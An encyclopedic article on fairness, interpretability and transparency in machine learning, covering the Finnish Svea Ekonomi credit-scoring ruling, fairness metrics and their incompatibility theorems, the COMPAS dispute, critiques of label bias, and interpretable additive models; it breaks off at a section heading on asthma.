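# Fairness, Interpretability and Transparency in Machine Learning, and the Monitoring of Decisions

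## How the research area formed and the terms it uses

Research on fairness, interpretability and transparency in machine learning studies the decisions that organisations make about people with the help of statistical models. In machine learning, a computer derives the rule for a decision from records of past cases, instead of a person writing it by hand. Lenders, employers, hospitals, schools and police forces use such models. Researchers ask whether the resulting decisions treat people justly, whether anyone can understand how they are made, who may see what information, and how the decisions turn out once a system is in use. The work draws on computer science, statistics, law, philosophy and the social sciences, and its main venue is the annual FAccT conference.

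### A loan refusal in Finland

In July 2015, a Finnish-speaking man in his thirties, living in a sparsely populated part of Finland, tried to buy building materials online on credit. The credit company Svea Ekonomi turned him down. *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, by AlgorithmWatch, a European research group that tracks automated decisions, describes the refusal in enough detail to follow it from start to finish.

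Svea Ekonomi checked its own records and a register of payment defaults, and found nothing against the applicant. It also used a score from an outside service. Because he had no defaults, the service based the score on his place of residence, gender, age and mother tongue. Svea Ekonomi did not look into his income, and the application form did not require it.

The label is the property that a system tries to predict, in this case a poor credit record. It is a stand-in for what the lender wants to know, which is whether this man will repay this loan. The records show how often people who resemble him have defaulted on something. A model is a function learned from data that turns facts about a case into a score, a class or a text. The model here was simple. It calculated the percentage of people in each group with poor credit records and assigned points accordingly. Men default more often than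 women, so men received fewer points. Finnish speakers received fewer points than Swedish speakers.

The points produced a score, which the lender compared with a threshold, the minimum score an applicant needs. The man's score fell below it. The decision is what someone does about the case based on the model's output, here a refusal. The outcome is what happens to people as a result, including who bears the errors. He did not get the loan, so nobody will learn whether he would have repaid it.

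The standard textbook, *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022), turns this chain into a loop that runs from the state of society through measurement, model and action to feedback. In lending, for example, an applicant whom lenders refuse builds up no record of repaying, so the next model is trained on data that lacks this record.

### Four questions about one refusal

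Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman investigated the case for more than a year before taking it to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal. The tribunal found it remarkable that the man would have received the loan if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish. In March 2018 it ruled that the company had committed multiple discrimination, and it prohibited the practice and set a conditional fine of €100,000. According to Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, the ombudsman called this the first legal decision on discrimination in automated lending and added that other creditors appeared to use similar scoring. While the tribunal applied a legal test to one man's treatment, researchers have added numerical measures that compare whole groups, and some of those measures conflict.

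Svea Ekonomi first told the applicant that its decision required no justification, and later pointed to the statistical rating. A different applicant complained to another authority, the Data Protection Ombudsman. EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019) reports that the Ombudsman found the company's notices did not describe the decision logic well enough for applicants to understand the grounds, and ordered the company to change them. A lender can make its decisions understandable in broadly two ways. It can use an interpretable model, one simple enough in form that a person can follow how it reaches its output, or it can add a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method produces afterward. Post-hoc explanations raise the issue of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what the model actually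 computes.

The applicant in Finland could not see the points for gender and language, though they would have been easy to understand. The problem was a lack of transparency, which is the availability to a given audience of information about a system, how it was made and how it is used. When a woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, how it had arrived at her score, the agency described in general terms the data it used but kept the variables behind her own score secret, according to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*. In that case, the Court of Justice of the EU held that scoring can itself count as an automated decision if lenders give the score a determining role. The distinction between a score and a decision is therefore less firm in law than in technical terms. Secrecy also affects contestability, the ability of an affected person to challenge a decision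 on grounds that could change it, because it is hard to object to points for one's mother tongue without knowing that they exist.

Monitoring is the repeated measurement of a system's inputs, decisions and outcomes while it is in use. It is needed to learn how such decisions turn out, because no single case file can show this. An audit is a narrower, bounded examination of a system against a stated standard, carried out by insiders or outsiders. Even after a good audit, one reason to keep monitoring is drift, a change over time in the cases a model receives or in how their features relate to the outcomes it predicts. For example, a scoring model fitted during an economic boom may misjudge applicants in a recession.

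### Counting the errors

Most measures of how decisions turn out start from a table called a confusion matrix, which sorts cases by what the model predicted and what was true. In a made-up example, a lender's model flags applicants it predicts will default, and 200 of 1,000 applicants really would.

| | Would default | Would repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 120 (true positives) | 40 (false positives) | 160 |
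| Model does not flag | 80 (false negatives) | 760 (true negatives) | 840 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

"Positive" means only that the model flagged the applicant, which is bad news for the applicant. The 40 false positives are people the lender refuses who would have repaid, and the 80 false negatives are people who receive a loan and default on it. At least initially, the applicant bears the harm of a false positive and the lender bears the harm of a false negative.

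Three rates recur throughout the literature:

- The base rate is the share of a group that truly has the property in question: 200 / 1,000, or 20%.
- The false positive rate is the share flagged among people who should not be: 40 / 800, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged people who truly have the property: 120 / 160, or 75%.

The last two are easy to confuse. The false positive rate is 5%, but 40 of the 160 refusals, or 25%, are mistaken. The gap between these figures depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose a second group of 1,000 applicants includes only 40 who would default, and the model again catches 60% of the defaulters and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It now flags 24 people correctly and 48 wrongly, so precision drops to one third. Two groups can thus have identical error rates even though flagged applicants in one are much more likely to default than those in the other.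 Conflicts between fairness measures arise from this difference.

Moving the threshold also changes the table. A stricter lender refuses more applicants who would have defaulted, but also more who would have repaid. No threshold removes both errors unless the score perfectly separates the two kinds of applicant.

In practice, a lender sees whether the 840 people it lends to repay, but never learns whether the 160 it turns down would have repaid. All three rates depend on those missing outcomes, so the lender cannot calculate any of them for all its applicants from its own records.

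### From a workshop to a conference

These concerns came together as a field in the mid-2010s. In December 2014 Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt, two of the textbook's three authors, ran a one-day workshop in Montreal at the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, the workshop's statement of aims, drew on a White House review of big data from earlier that year, which had warned of discriminatory effects without discriminatory intent and of an "opaque decision-making environment". The organisers asked researchers what formal properties of fairness are meaningful, how to design classifiers (models that sort cases into classes) that are expressive and still easy to interpret, whether a classifier stays accurate once the public knows which signals it relies on, and whether there are practical ways to test an existing classifier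 for compliance with a policy. These questions cover fairness, interpretability, transparency and audit, but not the monitoring of decisions after a classifier goes into use.

The talks ranged more widely. *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), a post on the blog mathbabe by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who sat on the closing panel, describes several of them. Foster Provost presented a method for explaining a black box, a model too large and messy to read, by ranking the Facebook "likes" that contributed most to a given prediction. Ed Felten and Josh Kroll proposed encrypted paper trails that would let an organisation prove it had applied the same algorithm to everyone, though this would not show whether the algorithm was fair. Michael Tschantz and Anupam Datta had tested Google's advertising from outside with simulated users, and found that "men" saw far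 more advertisements connected with jobs paying over $200,000 than "women" did. The panel argued over whether credit scoring models should be open source.

The workshop grew into a conference, which first met in February 2018 at New York University's law school under the name FAT*. It announced 17 peer-reviewed papers, six tutorials and more than 450 attendees. One of the two best-paper awards went to a mathematical analysis of how much fairness reduces accuracy, the other to a case study of a risk model that helped staff screen calls to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The conference joined the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, in 2019. It changed its name to FAccT, short for Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, right after its 2020 meeting.

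In *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) coded all 224 FAccT papers from 2018 to 2021 by topic. Fairness was a topic in 69% of them, and transparency and accountability in 26% each (a paper could count under several topics). Most of the fairness papers dealt with disparities in outcomes between social groups, and few with the fairness of procedures. Papers on accountability mostly proposed technical auditing tools or industry standards, and contained little on regulation or its enforcement. The papers also drew on a narrow range of evidence. Of the 75 that used an off-the-shelf dataset, nearly half used one of three: census incomes, German credit records, or COMPAS, a set of risk scores from the American criminal justice system. Only 23 papers gathered original empirical data.

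Laufer and colleagues also surveyed the community, whose members tended to think that the work had had less effect on the world than they had hoped. Only 60 of the 918 people contacted replied, so this finding deserves some caution. The coding of the papers does not depend on the survey but is consistent with it, suggesting that the field has more definitions than observations of systems in use. The research is also limited geographically. *From Web(logs) to Web(AI)* (2026) cites an estimate that 84% of FAccT studies looked exclusively at Western populations.

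The programme has since broadened. FAccT (2025) accepted 218 of 812 submissions, and more than half of the submissions carried the tag "evaluations and evaluation practices". FAccT (2026) accepted 325 of 985. Of the accepted papers, 115 focused primarily on evaluation, 78 on people's experiences and interactions with systems, 40 on power and practice, and about 30 each on system development, law and philosophy. FAccT's *List of accepted papers* for 2025 includes papers on language models in mental health care, emotion recognition in job interviews, and gathering evidence for "fairness assurance". Another paper on the list audits the bias audits required under a New York City law on hiring software. The FAccT call for 2026 listed interpretability, audits and "assurance testing" as separate topics.

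Industry influence, one of the worries from the 2022 survey, remains a concern. The sponsors in 2025 included Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to ACM's *World's Leading AI Ethics Experts Gather in Athens* (2025).

### Explaining a model and assuring its outcomes

Interpretability and assurance are separate topics. An explanation describes why a model gave a particular output. Assurance is a claim, justified by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated setting, and it covers the decisions that people make with the model. Explaining why a loan was refused requires knowing what the model computed from that applicant's file, but assurance of the lending system also depends on error counts for the groups it affects, a check that its criteria are lawful, and some knowledge of what staff do with the scores.

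Finnish lending provides another example of explanation without assurance. In 2025, seven years after the tribunal's ruling, Finland's financial supervisor (FIN-FSA) examined how lenders assess applicants for unsecured consumer credit. Its *Thematic review on the assessment of consumers' creditworthiness* (2026) found that some lenders had never assessed whether the criteria in their scoring models were lawful under equality legislation. The supervisor has required the lenders to remedy the shortcomings. It also drew attention to amendments to the Consumer Protection Act, due to enter into force in November 2026, under which a lender that rejects an application must as a rule give its grounds in writing if the consumer asks. A lender could meet that duty by truthfully telling each applicant which criterion led to the rejection, and still not know whether it was entitled to use that criterion.

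Explanations are still relevant to assurance. In the Svea Ekonomi case, the tribunal could identify the discrimination because the investigation had revealed the points system, so the explanation served as evidence against the system.

The reverse case comes from American mortgages. Barocas and colleagues cite 2002 research by Gates, Perry and Zorn, which found that automated underwriting, the assessment of loan applications by a statistical system, was more accurate and less racially disparate than human judgement. A lender could use such a comparison to support a claim about outcomes without explaining any individual decision, and a family whose application was rejected would learn nothing from it about their own case. The comparison would also support the claim only for the loans it covered, so the lender would have to measure again for a different population of borrowers or a different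 housing market.

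## What fairness means and why its measures conflict

In the Svea Ekonomi case, the Finnish tribunal compared one man with imagined versions of himself who were female or spoke Swedish. Researchers have turned that comparison, and several others, into formulas. Mitchell (2019), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, traces this work back more than half a century to tests used in education and hiring, and finds that some early definitions of fairness are identical to those in machine learning today.

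In the fairness definitions, Y = 1 means that a person truly has the property the organisation wants to predict, such as a future default. F = 1 means that the model flags the person, and G is the person's group, a or b. P(F = 1 | G = a) is the probability that the model flags a member of group a.

### Comparing groups

Equal selection rates, also called statistical parity or demographic parity, means that the model flags the same share of each group:

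P(F = 1 | G = a) = P(F = 1 | G = b)

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) considers this measure well suited to hiring and admissions, where an employer or college may want, or be legally required, to take people from each group in proportion. The measure is also easy to calculate, because it does not depend on who would have done well in the job. But *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) points out that an employer can meet it by picking qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as the shares match. The measure would also rule out a perfect model. If 20% of one group and 4% of another will default, a lender that knew exactly who they were could not refuse only them.

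Equal error rates, or equalized odds, compares people whose true status is the same:

P(F = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(F = 1 | Y = y, G = b), for y = 0 and for y = 1

With y = 0 this equalises false positive rates, and with y = 1 it equalises true positive rates, the share of true cases that the model flags. Hardt and his co-authors also proposed a weaker version, equal opportunity, which applies only to people who merit the good outcome. In lending, it means that everyone who would repay has the same chance of a loan, whatever their group. A perfectly accurate model always meets this requirement. If a model is worse at recognising good borrowers in one group, the lender has a reason to collect better data about them, because it can no longer leave that group to bear the consequences of what it doesn't know.

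*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) sets out the main objection to equalising error rates, which economists call infra-marginality. It points out that law and economics usually treat a decision as fair if the same standard applies to everyone at the margin, whereas error rates also depend on people far from it. Suppose a lender knows each applicant's exact risk of default and refuses anyone above 50%. In group a, 100 applicants have a 60% risk and 100 have a 20% risk. In group b, 20 have a 60% risk and 180 have a 20% risk. The lender refuses 40 of the 120 people in group a who would have repaid, a false positive rate of 33%. In group b it refuses 8 of the 152 who would have repaid, or 5%. To equalise the rates, the lender would have to refuse safer applicants in group b or accept riskier ones in group a. Hu and Chen showed that enforcing equality can even leave every group worse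 off, a result that *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) discusses as the "leveling down objection".

Equal precision, or predictive parity, starts from the flag instead of the truth:

P(Y = 1 | F = 1, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | F = 1, G = b)

Calibration extends the same idea to every value s of a score S:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = b)

A stricter version also requires the score to be a true probability, so that in each group, 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 have the property. Calibration matters most when a person reads the score. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, an American newsroom's study of a risk score for criminal defendants, found that 61.2% of men rated high risk re-offended within two years, but only 47.5% of women with the same rating. A judge who interprets the rating the same way for both will be too harsh on the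 women.

Yet a calibrated score can be very crude. If a lender scored each applicant by the exact default rate of people of the same sex, age and mother tongue, the score would be perfectly calibrated for each of those groups. Svea Ekonomi based its refusal on a score built in much that way, and the tribunal ruled the refusal discriminatory.

### Comparing individuals

Chouldechova and Roth (2018) observe in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* that measures averaged over a group guarantee little to any one member of it. Two other definitions apply to individuals.

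Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. They assume a metric d(x, y), a number from 0 to 1 for how different two people are with respect to the task. M(x) stands for the probabilities of the possible decisions about person x, and D for the distance between two such sets of probabilities. The condition is:

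D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of refusal may differ by at most 10 percentage points. This seems right where two people have the same income, debts and payment history, and a lender refuses one of them for no reason connected with credit. The rule also prevents some abuses that equal selection rates permit, such as picking members of a group at random instead of on merit, which gives the whole group a bad track record.

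Dwork and her co-authors say that one of the most challenging parts of their framework is justifying the assumption that a suitable metric is available. Chouldechova and Roth describe a majority group whose members hire tutors, take a college entrance test several times and report only their best score, while members of a minority group take it once without a tutor. A metric based on the test would count two students with equal scores as similar, although the minority student may well be stronger. Correcting the metric requires judging how much the tutoring helped, which is a large part of deciding what is fair.

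Counterfactual fairness is closer to what the Finnish tribunal did. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. Let X be the facts known about the person, and F(b) the decision that would have followed if the person had belonged to group b:

P(F(a) = f | X = x, G = a) = P(F(b) = f | X = x, G = a), for every decision f

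Calculating F(b) requires a causal model, which is a set of equations describing how variables affect one another. The analyst uses the known facts about a person to infer their unobserved background traits, changes their group in the equations, and recomputes everything that depends on it, including the decision.

In the paper's example, an insurer charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers like them. Members of one ethnic group also like red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else and have no more accidents, so the insurer overcharges them. This correctly counts as unfair under the definition, because a member of that group would probably have bought a different car and paid less if they had belonged to another group.

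If race affects college applicants' test scores, through schooling for instance, a strict causal definition of fairness bars the college from using the scores in the ordinary way. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) adds applicants' age, which race does not affect, to such an example and shows that the permitted policies would admit students by age alone. More generally, such definitions typically lead to policies that are worse than some available alternative on every goal the college has, including diversity. This result depends on conditions that do not hold in every setting. Even where it does not apply, counterfactual fairness depends on having the right causal model, and data alone rarely settle which model is right.

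### Leaving out the protected attribute

A simpler idea, called fairness through unawareness, is to delete race, sex or language from the data. It usually fails because other features, which Hardt and his co-authors call redundant encodings, carry the same information. Dwork and her co-authors cite a study that predicted whether men were gay from the sexual preferences of their male friends on Facebook, so deleting a man's own answer would not have hidden it. Redlining, the refusal of financial services to particular neighbourhoods, usually because the residents are poor or people of color, uses the address as a substitute for the group. A model trained to predict loan defaults can make the same substitution without anyone intending it, because it uses whatever features help, and some of them help because they track the group.

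Deleting a protected attribute can also create unfairness. In the red car example, suppose that a person's liking for red cars equals aggressiveness plus a fixed amount for members of the ethnic group. A model that includes group membership can subtract that amount to recover aggressiveness, which is what the insurer wants to know. A model without it can use only the liking for red cars, so it overcharges members of the group. Similarly, in the COMPAS data, a score that ignores sex overstates women's risk relative to men's. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, offered a separate test for women, but the county in ProPublica's study did not use it.

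An organisation may have good reason to keep a protected attribute out of a decision, and the law may require it to do so. But the organisation still needs to hold that attribute somewhere, because nobody can calculate the group measures without it.

### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova's paper connects the base rate, precision and the two error rates in one equation, which takes a few steps to derive. The derivation starts with a group of N people with base rate p. TPR is the true positive rate, FPR is the false positive rate, and PPV (positive predictive value) is precision.

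1. The group contains p × N true cases, so the model correctly flags TPR × p × N people.
2. Those people make up a share PPV of everyone flagged. For each correct flag there are therefore (1 − PPV) / PPV mistaken ones, which gives TPR × p × N × (1 − PPV) / PPV false positives in all.
3. The false positive rate is this number divided by the (1 − p) × N people who are not true cases. N cancels out:

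FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

Suppose a model has a precision of 0.6 and a true positive rate of 0.6 in two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.3. In the first group, it flags 300 of the 500 true cases and 200 of the other 500 people, a false positive rate of 40%. In the second, it flags 180 of the 300 true cases and 120 of the other 700 people, a false positive rate of about 17%. Someone who is not a true case is therefore more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second. No adjustment can remove this difference without changing the precision, true positive rates or base rates.

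Chouldechova lists the options for handling this conflict. A developer can keep precision equal across groups and let either the false positive rates or the false negative rates differ. The false negative rate is the share of true cases missed (1 − TPR). The developer can instead equalise both error rates, for example by setting a different threshold for each group, and let precision differ.

Equal selection rates conflict with equal error rates for a similar reason. The share of a group that a model flags is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. In the earlier lending example, the two groups had the same error rates, but the model flagged 160 people in one and 72 in the other because their base rates differed. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) therefore recommends that organisations examine base rates before they rely on equal selection rates, a measure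 that many legal and professional frameworks have adopted.

These results concern a flag at one threshold. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general theorem about scores. It involves three conditions. The first is calibration within each group, in the strict sense that scores are true probabilities. The other two are balance conditions, which require that true cases have the same average score in both groups, and that people who are not true cases do as well. A score can meet all three conditions only if prediction is perfect or the two groups have equal base rates.

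Let u be the average score among people who are not true cases, and v the average among true cases. Balance makes u and v the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, p, so (1 − p) × u + p × v = p, which rearranges to u × (1 − p) / p = 1 − v. The right-hand side is the same for both groups. If the base rates differ, (1 − p) / p differs too, and the equation can hold for both groups only if u is 0 and v is 1. Every true case then has a score of 1 and everyone else has a score of 0, so every score is correct.

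Kleinberg and his co-authors also proved that a score can approximately meet all the conditions only if it comes close to perfect prediction or the groups have nearly equal base rates. The theorem applies to any method of assigning scores, so a judge who estimates risks without a computer faces the same limit.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS gives criminal defendants a score from 1 to 10 for their risk of re-offending. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica obtained the scores of 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request and matched them with later criminal records. To calculate error rates, it used 7,214 defendants with at least two years of follow-up, treated any score above 4 as a flag, and counted a new arrest within two years as re-offending.

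| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the COMPAS risk score was biased. Black defendants who were not arrested again were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a higher-risk score, and white defendants who were arrested again were more likely than Black ones to have received a low score. Northpointe replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity, since a higher-risk score was about equally likely to be correct for either group. Flores and colleagues, who also criticized ProPublica, showed that the score was calibrated. Chouldechova confirmed on the same data that COMPAS was approximately calibrated, that it had equal precision at the thresholds in question, and that its error rates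 were unequal.

Both sides calculated correctly. ProPublica measured how many of the people who were not arrested again had been flagged, while Northpointe measured how many of the flagged people were arrested again. The identity connects the two sets of figures, giving 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72 = 0.45 for Black defendants and 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52 = 0.23 for white defendants.

The identity does not show that the whole gap was unavoidable. If COMPAS had flagged 72% of white re-offenders too, with the same precision, the false positive rate would have been 32% for white defendants, compared with 45% for Black defendants. The gap would have shrunk from 21 percentage points to 13. Differences in criminal history do not explain the whole gap either. Among defendants who were not arrested again, the odds of a higher-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.7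 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge.

Unequal error rates matter more when a flag leads to a penalty. Chouldechova considered a rule under which flagged defendants receive the longest permitted sentence and everyone else receives the shortest. Among people who would not re-offend, the difference between the groups' average sentences equals the gap in false positive rates times the difference between the longest and shortest sentences. If a flag added one year, Black defendants who would not re-offend would serve about two and a half months more on average, a difference that precision does not measure.

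*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's dataset kept too many re-offenders, which raised the overall re-offending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The precision figures therefore need correcting, though the error rates hardly change. A deeper problem is that the data record arrests rather than offences. American police at the time cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some people counted as not re-offending probably did re-offend. If police catch offenders at different rates in different groups, every figure in the table except the number of defendants could be misleading.

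### Unjust structures and wrong labels

Some critics argue that choosing between these measures leaves the worst unfairness unaddressed. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) discusses algorithms that send police to minority neighbourhoods because recorded crime is higher there. Injustice helped to produce those concentrations of crime, and equal error rates would not change that. The paper also draws on the philosophers Lazar and Stone, who hold that the same gap in false positive rates is morally worse in a society where the disadvantaged group suffers greater background injustice. On that view, no fixed gap can be the acceptable limit in every society.

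Tang, London and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* that categories such as race and sex are too coarse to reveal structural injustice. An audit that compared only races and sexes would miss gaps between people of the same race and sex. In Californian census data, for example, the median income of African American women was $38,000 in the least deprived areas and $18,800 in the most deprived. In the records of an American hospital system with one screening guideline for everyone, white women's median age at first breast cancer screening differed by nearly five years between rich and poor areas.

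They also use a mathematical model to show how a remedy aimed at one attribute can cause harm. In the model, a selective college reserves places for an underrepresented minority, and applicants' preparation depends on whether they come from a rich or a poor region. Majority applicants from the poor region must meet a higher standard than minority applicants from the rich one, unless the regional gap is large enough. They assume that race makes no difference to preparation within a region, which leaves out discrimination inside schools. The model therefore shows that the harm is possible, but not how common it is.

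*Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from a setting closer to everyday practice. Colleges often buy software that predicts which students will drop out, and can adjust its scores but not the model behind them. The researchers built such a model from 168,550 student records at a college in Ontario and tried six methods of adjusting its output. The adjustments moved errors from one group to another without consistently reducing them. Two of them favoured groups that were already doing well, because the researchers' implementations treated a group's small size as the sign of disadvantage. The researchers use "fairness theatre" to describe the result, where measures on a dashboard converge but struggling students still don't get a call from an adviser. The study covers a single college and simulates the limits that a vendor would impose, but others could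 easily copy its method of counting who gains and who loses from each correction.

Defenders of statistical measures can answer much of this with better statistics. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, accepts that structure matters but traces many failures to audits that compare one number with a fixed limit. Under an American rule of thumb, for example, a selection rate below four fifths of another group's is a warning sign. If an employer hires half of all applicants without any bias, a subgroup of ten will fall below that limit about 17% of the time by chance. Ferrara's tests account for group size and identify groups too small to support any conclusion. Another method in the thesis detects biases that cancel out, such as when a model favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so that selection rates look equal. It trains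 a second model to predict people's group from how much each feature contributed to their score. If the predictions are better than chance, the first model is treating the groups differently.

The structural critics also propose a statistical measure. Tang and colleagues' "Social Determinant Parity" compares outcomes across levels of neighbourhood deprivation or access to services. The calculation has the same form as equal selection rates, although they argue that deprivation is not just another protected attribute, because it describes places that a government could improve. On this point the two sides differ mainly over which groups to compare and whether to fix the model or improve the neighbourhood.

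Wrong labels are a harder problem, because most of the measures treat the label as the truth. The problem can arise even when the records contain no errors. The health-care risk score audited by Obermeyer and colleagues, for example, predicted the cost of care as a stand-in for the need for it. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tested a model that had to mark out regions of celebrity photographs, deliberately corrupting labels and keeping the correct ones for comparison. When the corruption level rose from 50% to 75%, the gap between groups measured with the corrupted labels fell from 11.4% to 10.0%, which looked like an improvement, but the true gap rose from 5.5% to 17.0%.

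Adding more data does not necessarily help. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that when a disadvantaged group's labels are even fairly weakly biased, the group can be better off if the developer leaves it out of the training data. Hardt and colleagues proved that situations which differ in how fair they seem can produce exactly the same joint statistics of groups, predictions and labels, so no test based on those statistics alone can distinguish them. An auditor who suspects the labels are biased needs other evidence, such as residents' crime reports to compare with arrests.

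### Choosing the measure

An official who monitored COMPAS by its precision would record a gap of 4 percentage points between Black and white defendants, with flags slightly more reliable for Black defendants. An official who monitored false positive rates in the same data would record a gap of 21 points. Someone therefore has to choose the measure before monitoring begins, and decide which groups to compare, which label to trust and how large a gap to tolerate. The theorem does not show how to resolve the conflict between measures, and Kleinberg and his co-authors expressly decline to recommend a way.

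How a flag is used narrows the choice of fairness measure. Where a flag brings a penalty, as in bail or lending, the people wronged are those flagged by mistake, which is a reason to compare false positive rates. Where it brings help, such as an adviser's call to a struggling student, the people wronged are those the model misses, which is a reason to compare false negative rates. If officials read the scores themselves, calibration is hard to give up, because without it the same score means different things for different groups. When the label is doubtful, equal selection rates are useful because they don't depend on it, although they cannot show whether the right people were selected.

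Whoever chooses the measure of fairness also determines which disparities will count as faults once the system is in use. Dwork and colleagues imagined that a regulator or a civil rights organisation would set the similarity metric, which would be public and open to revision. In the colleges that McConvey and colleagues describe, the vendor defines the outcome and decides what the model optimises, while the college answers for the results. Amsterdam had to choose for itself when it built a model to screen welfare applications. A monitoring team that inherits the measure without the reasons for it cannot tell when the choice no longer makes sense.

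## What interpretability means: readable models and added explanations

Error rates can show that a model treats two groups differently, but not what in the model causes the difference. To find the cause, someone has to read the model or obtain an explanation of its outputs. Researchers use "interpretability" for both. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) says that papers on one often use the other's name, which makes the literature hard to follow even for specialists.

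Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain a system to people in terms they understand. They do not think every system needs it. Post offices sort letters by machine without explaining the results, because mistakes do little harm or because long use has shown that the machines work. They argue that interpretability is needed when a problem's specification is incomplete, meaning that the people who wrote it left out something they care about, often because they could not quantify it. Incompleteness differs from measurable uncertainty, such as a lender's uncertainty about a default rate estimated from a small sample. If the lender never thought to test for a kind of discrimination, it cannot calculate the effect, but someone who reads the model may notice the discrimination.

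### Reading a model and explaining it afterward

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls a model simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the input and the model's parameters in a reasonable time. The Finnish credit score met this test, since anyone with the points table could have added up an applicant's points. Whether a model is simulatable depends more on its size than its type. A decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, is easy to follow with ten branches but practically impossible with ten thousand. A compact neural network may be easier to work through than a linear model with very many features. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of interpretable models, therefore limits the depth of its trees.

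A model is decomposable if a person can understand each input, parameter and calculation separately. A loan officer could look up the weight for missed payments in a model with a thousand weights, even though nobody could add them all up in their head. This works only if the inputs are meaningful, and even then a weight can mislead. In Lipton's example of a flu risk model, the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or immune deficiency. If people who are old or immune-deficient get vaccinated more often, a model without those features will link vaccination to a higher risk of flu.

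Lipton also identifies algorithmic transparency, which concerns the training method. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will reach a single best solution, but they generally cannot prove this for deep neural networks. Such a proof is useful to a developer who has to retrain a model, but it does not help an applicant understand a refusal.

A post-hoc explanation requires none of these properties. It may be a sentence, a picture with the important regions highlighted, a set of similar past cases, or a simple model fitted around one prediction. Lipton observes that people explain their own decisions this way, and that the process behind a decision may differ from the process behind its explanation. Post-hoc explanations let a developer keep the most accurate model available and explain it afterward, but they can be plausible and misleading, whether or not anyone intends it.

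Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes how a model works in general, and a local one gives the reasons for one output. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that someone looking for bias needs a global explanation, while someone who has to justify a particular refusal needs a local one.

### One curve for each feature

Additive models show how far a model can go beyond a points table and remain decomposable. A generalized additive model has the form:

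g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, β₀ is a baseline, and each f is a curve that turns the value of one feature into points. The function g links the total to the expected outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome, the total is the logarithm of the odds, and the probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−total)). Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. In other additive models, the curves can bend, level off or jump.

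In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues used a version that also includes a few pairs of features, each drawn as a heat map. Their software builds every curve from many small decision trees, each using only one feature or one pair, and averages the results over repeated samples of the data. The explainable boosting machine, a widely used type of additive model, works the same way. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* classifies it as decomposable.

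One of their models estimates the risk that a patient with pneumonia will die. The baseline of about −2.2 corresponds to a probability of 10%. The age curve is flat at −0.27 up to age 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. A temperature above 41.5°C adds about 1. If every other term is zero, an 86-year-old with such a fever has a total of −2.2 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85, or a risk of 30%. A doctor can check each step and question any curve that looks wrong.

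The same method produced a model of hospital readmissions with 3,956 features and more than 4,000 terms. No one could simulate it, but a doctor could still examine any curve or list the six terms that raise a particular patient's risk the most.

### The rule that asthma lowers risk

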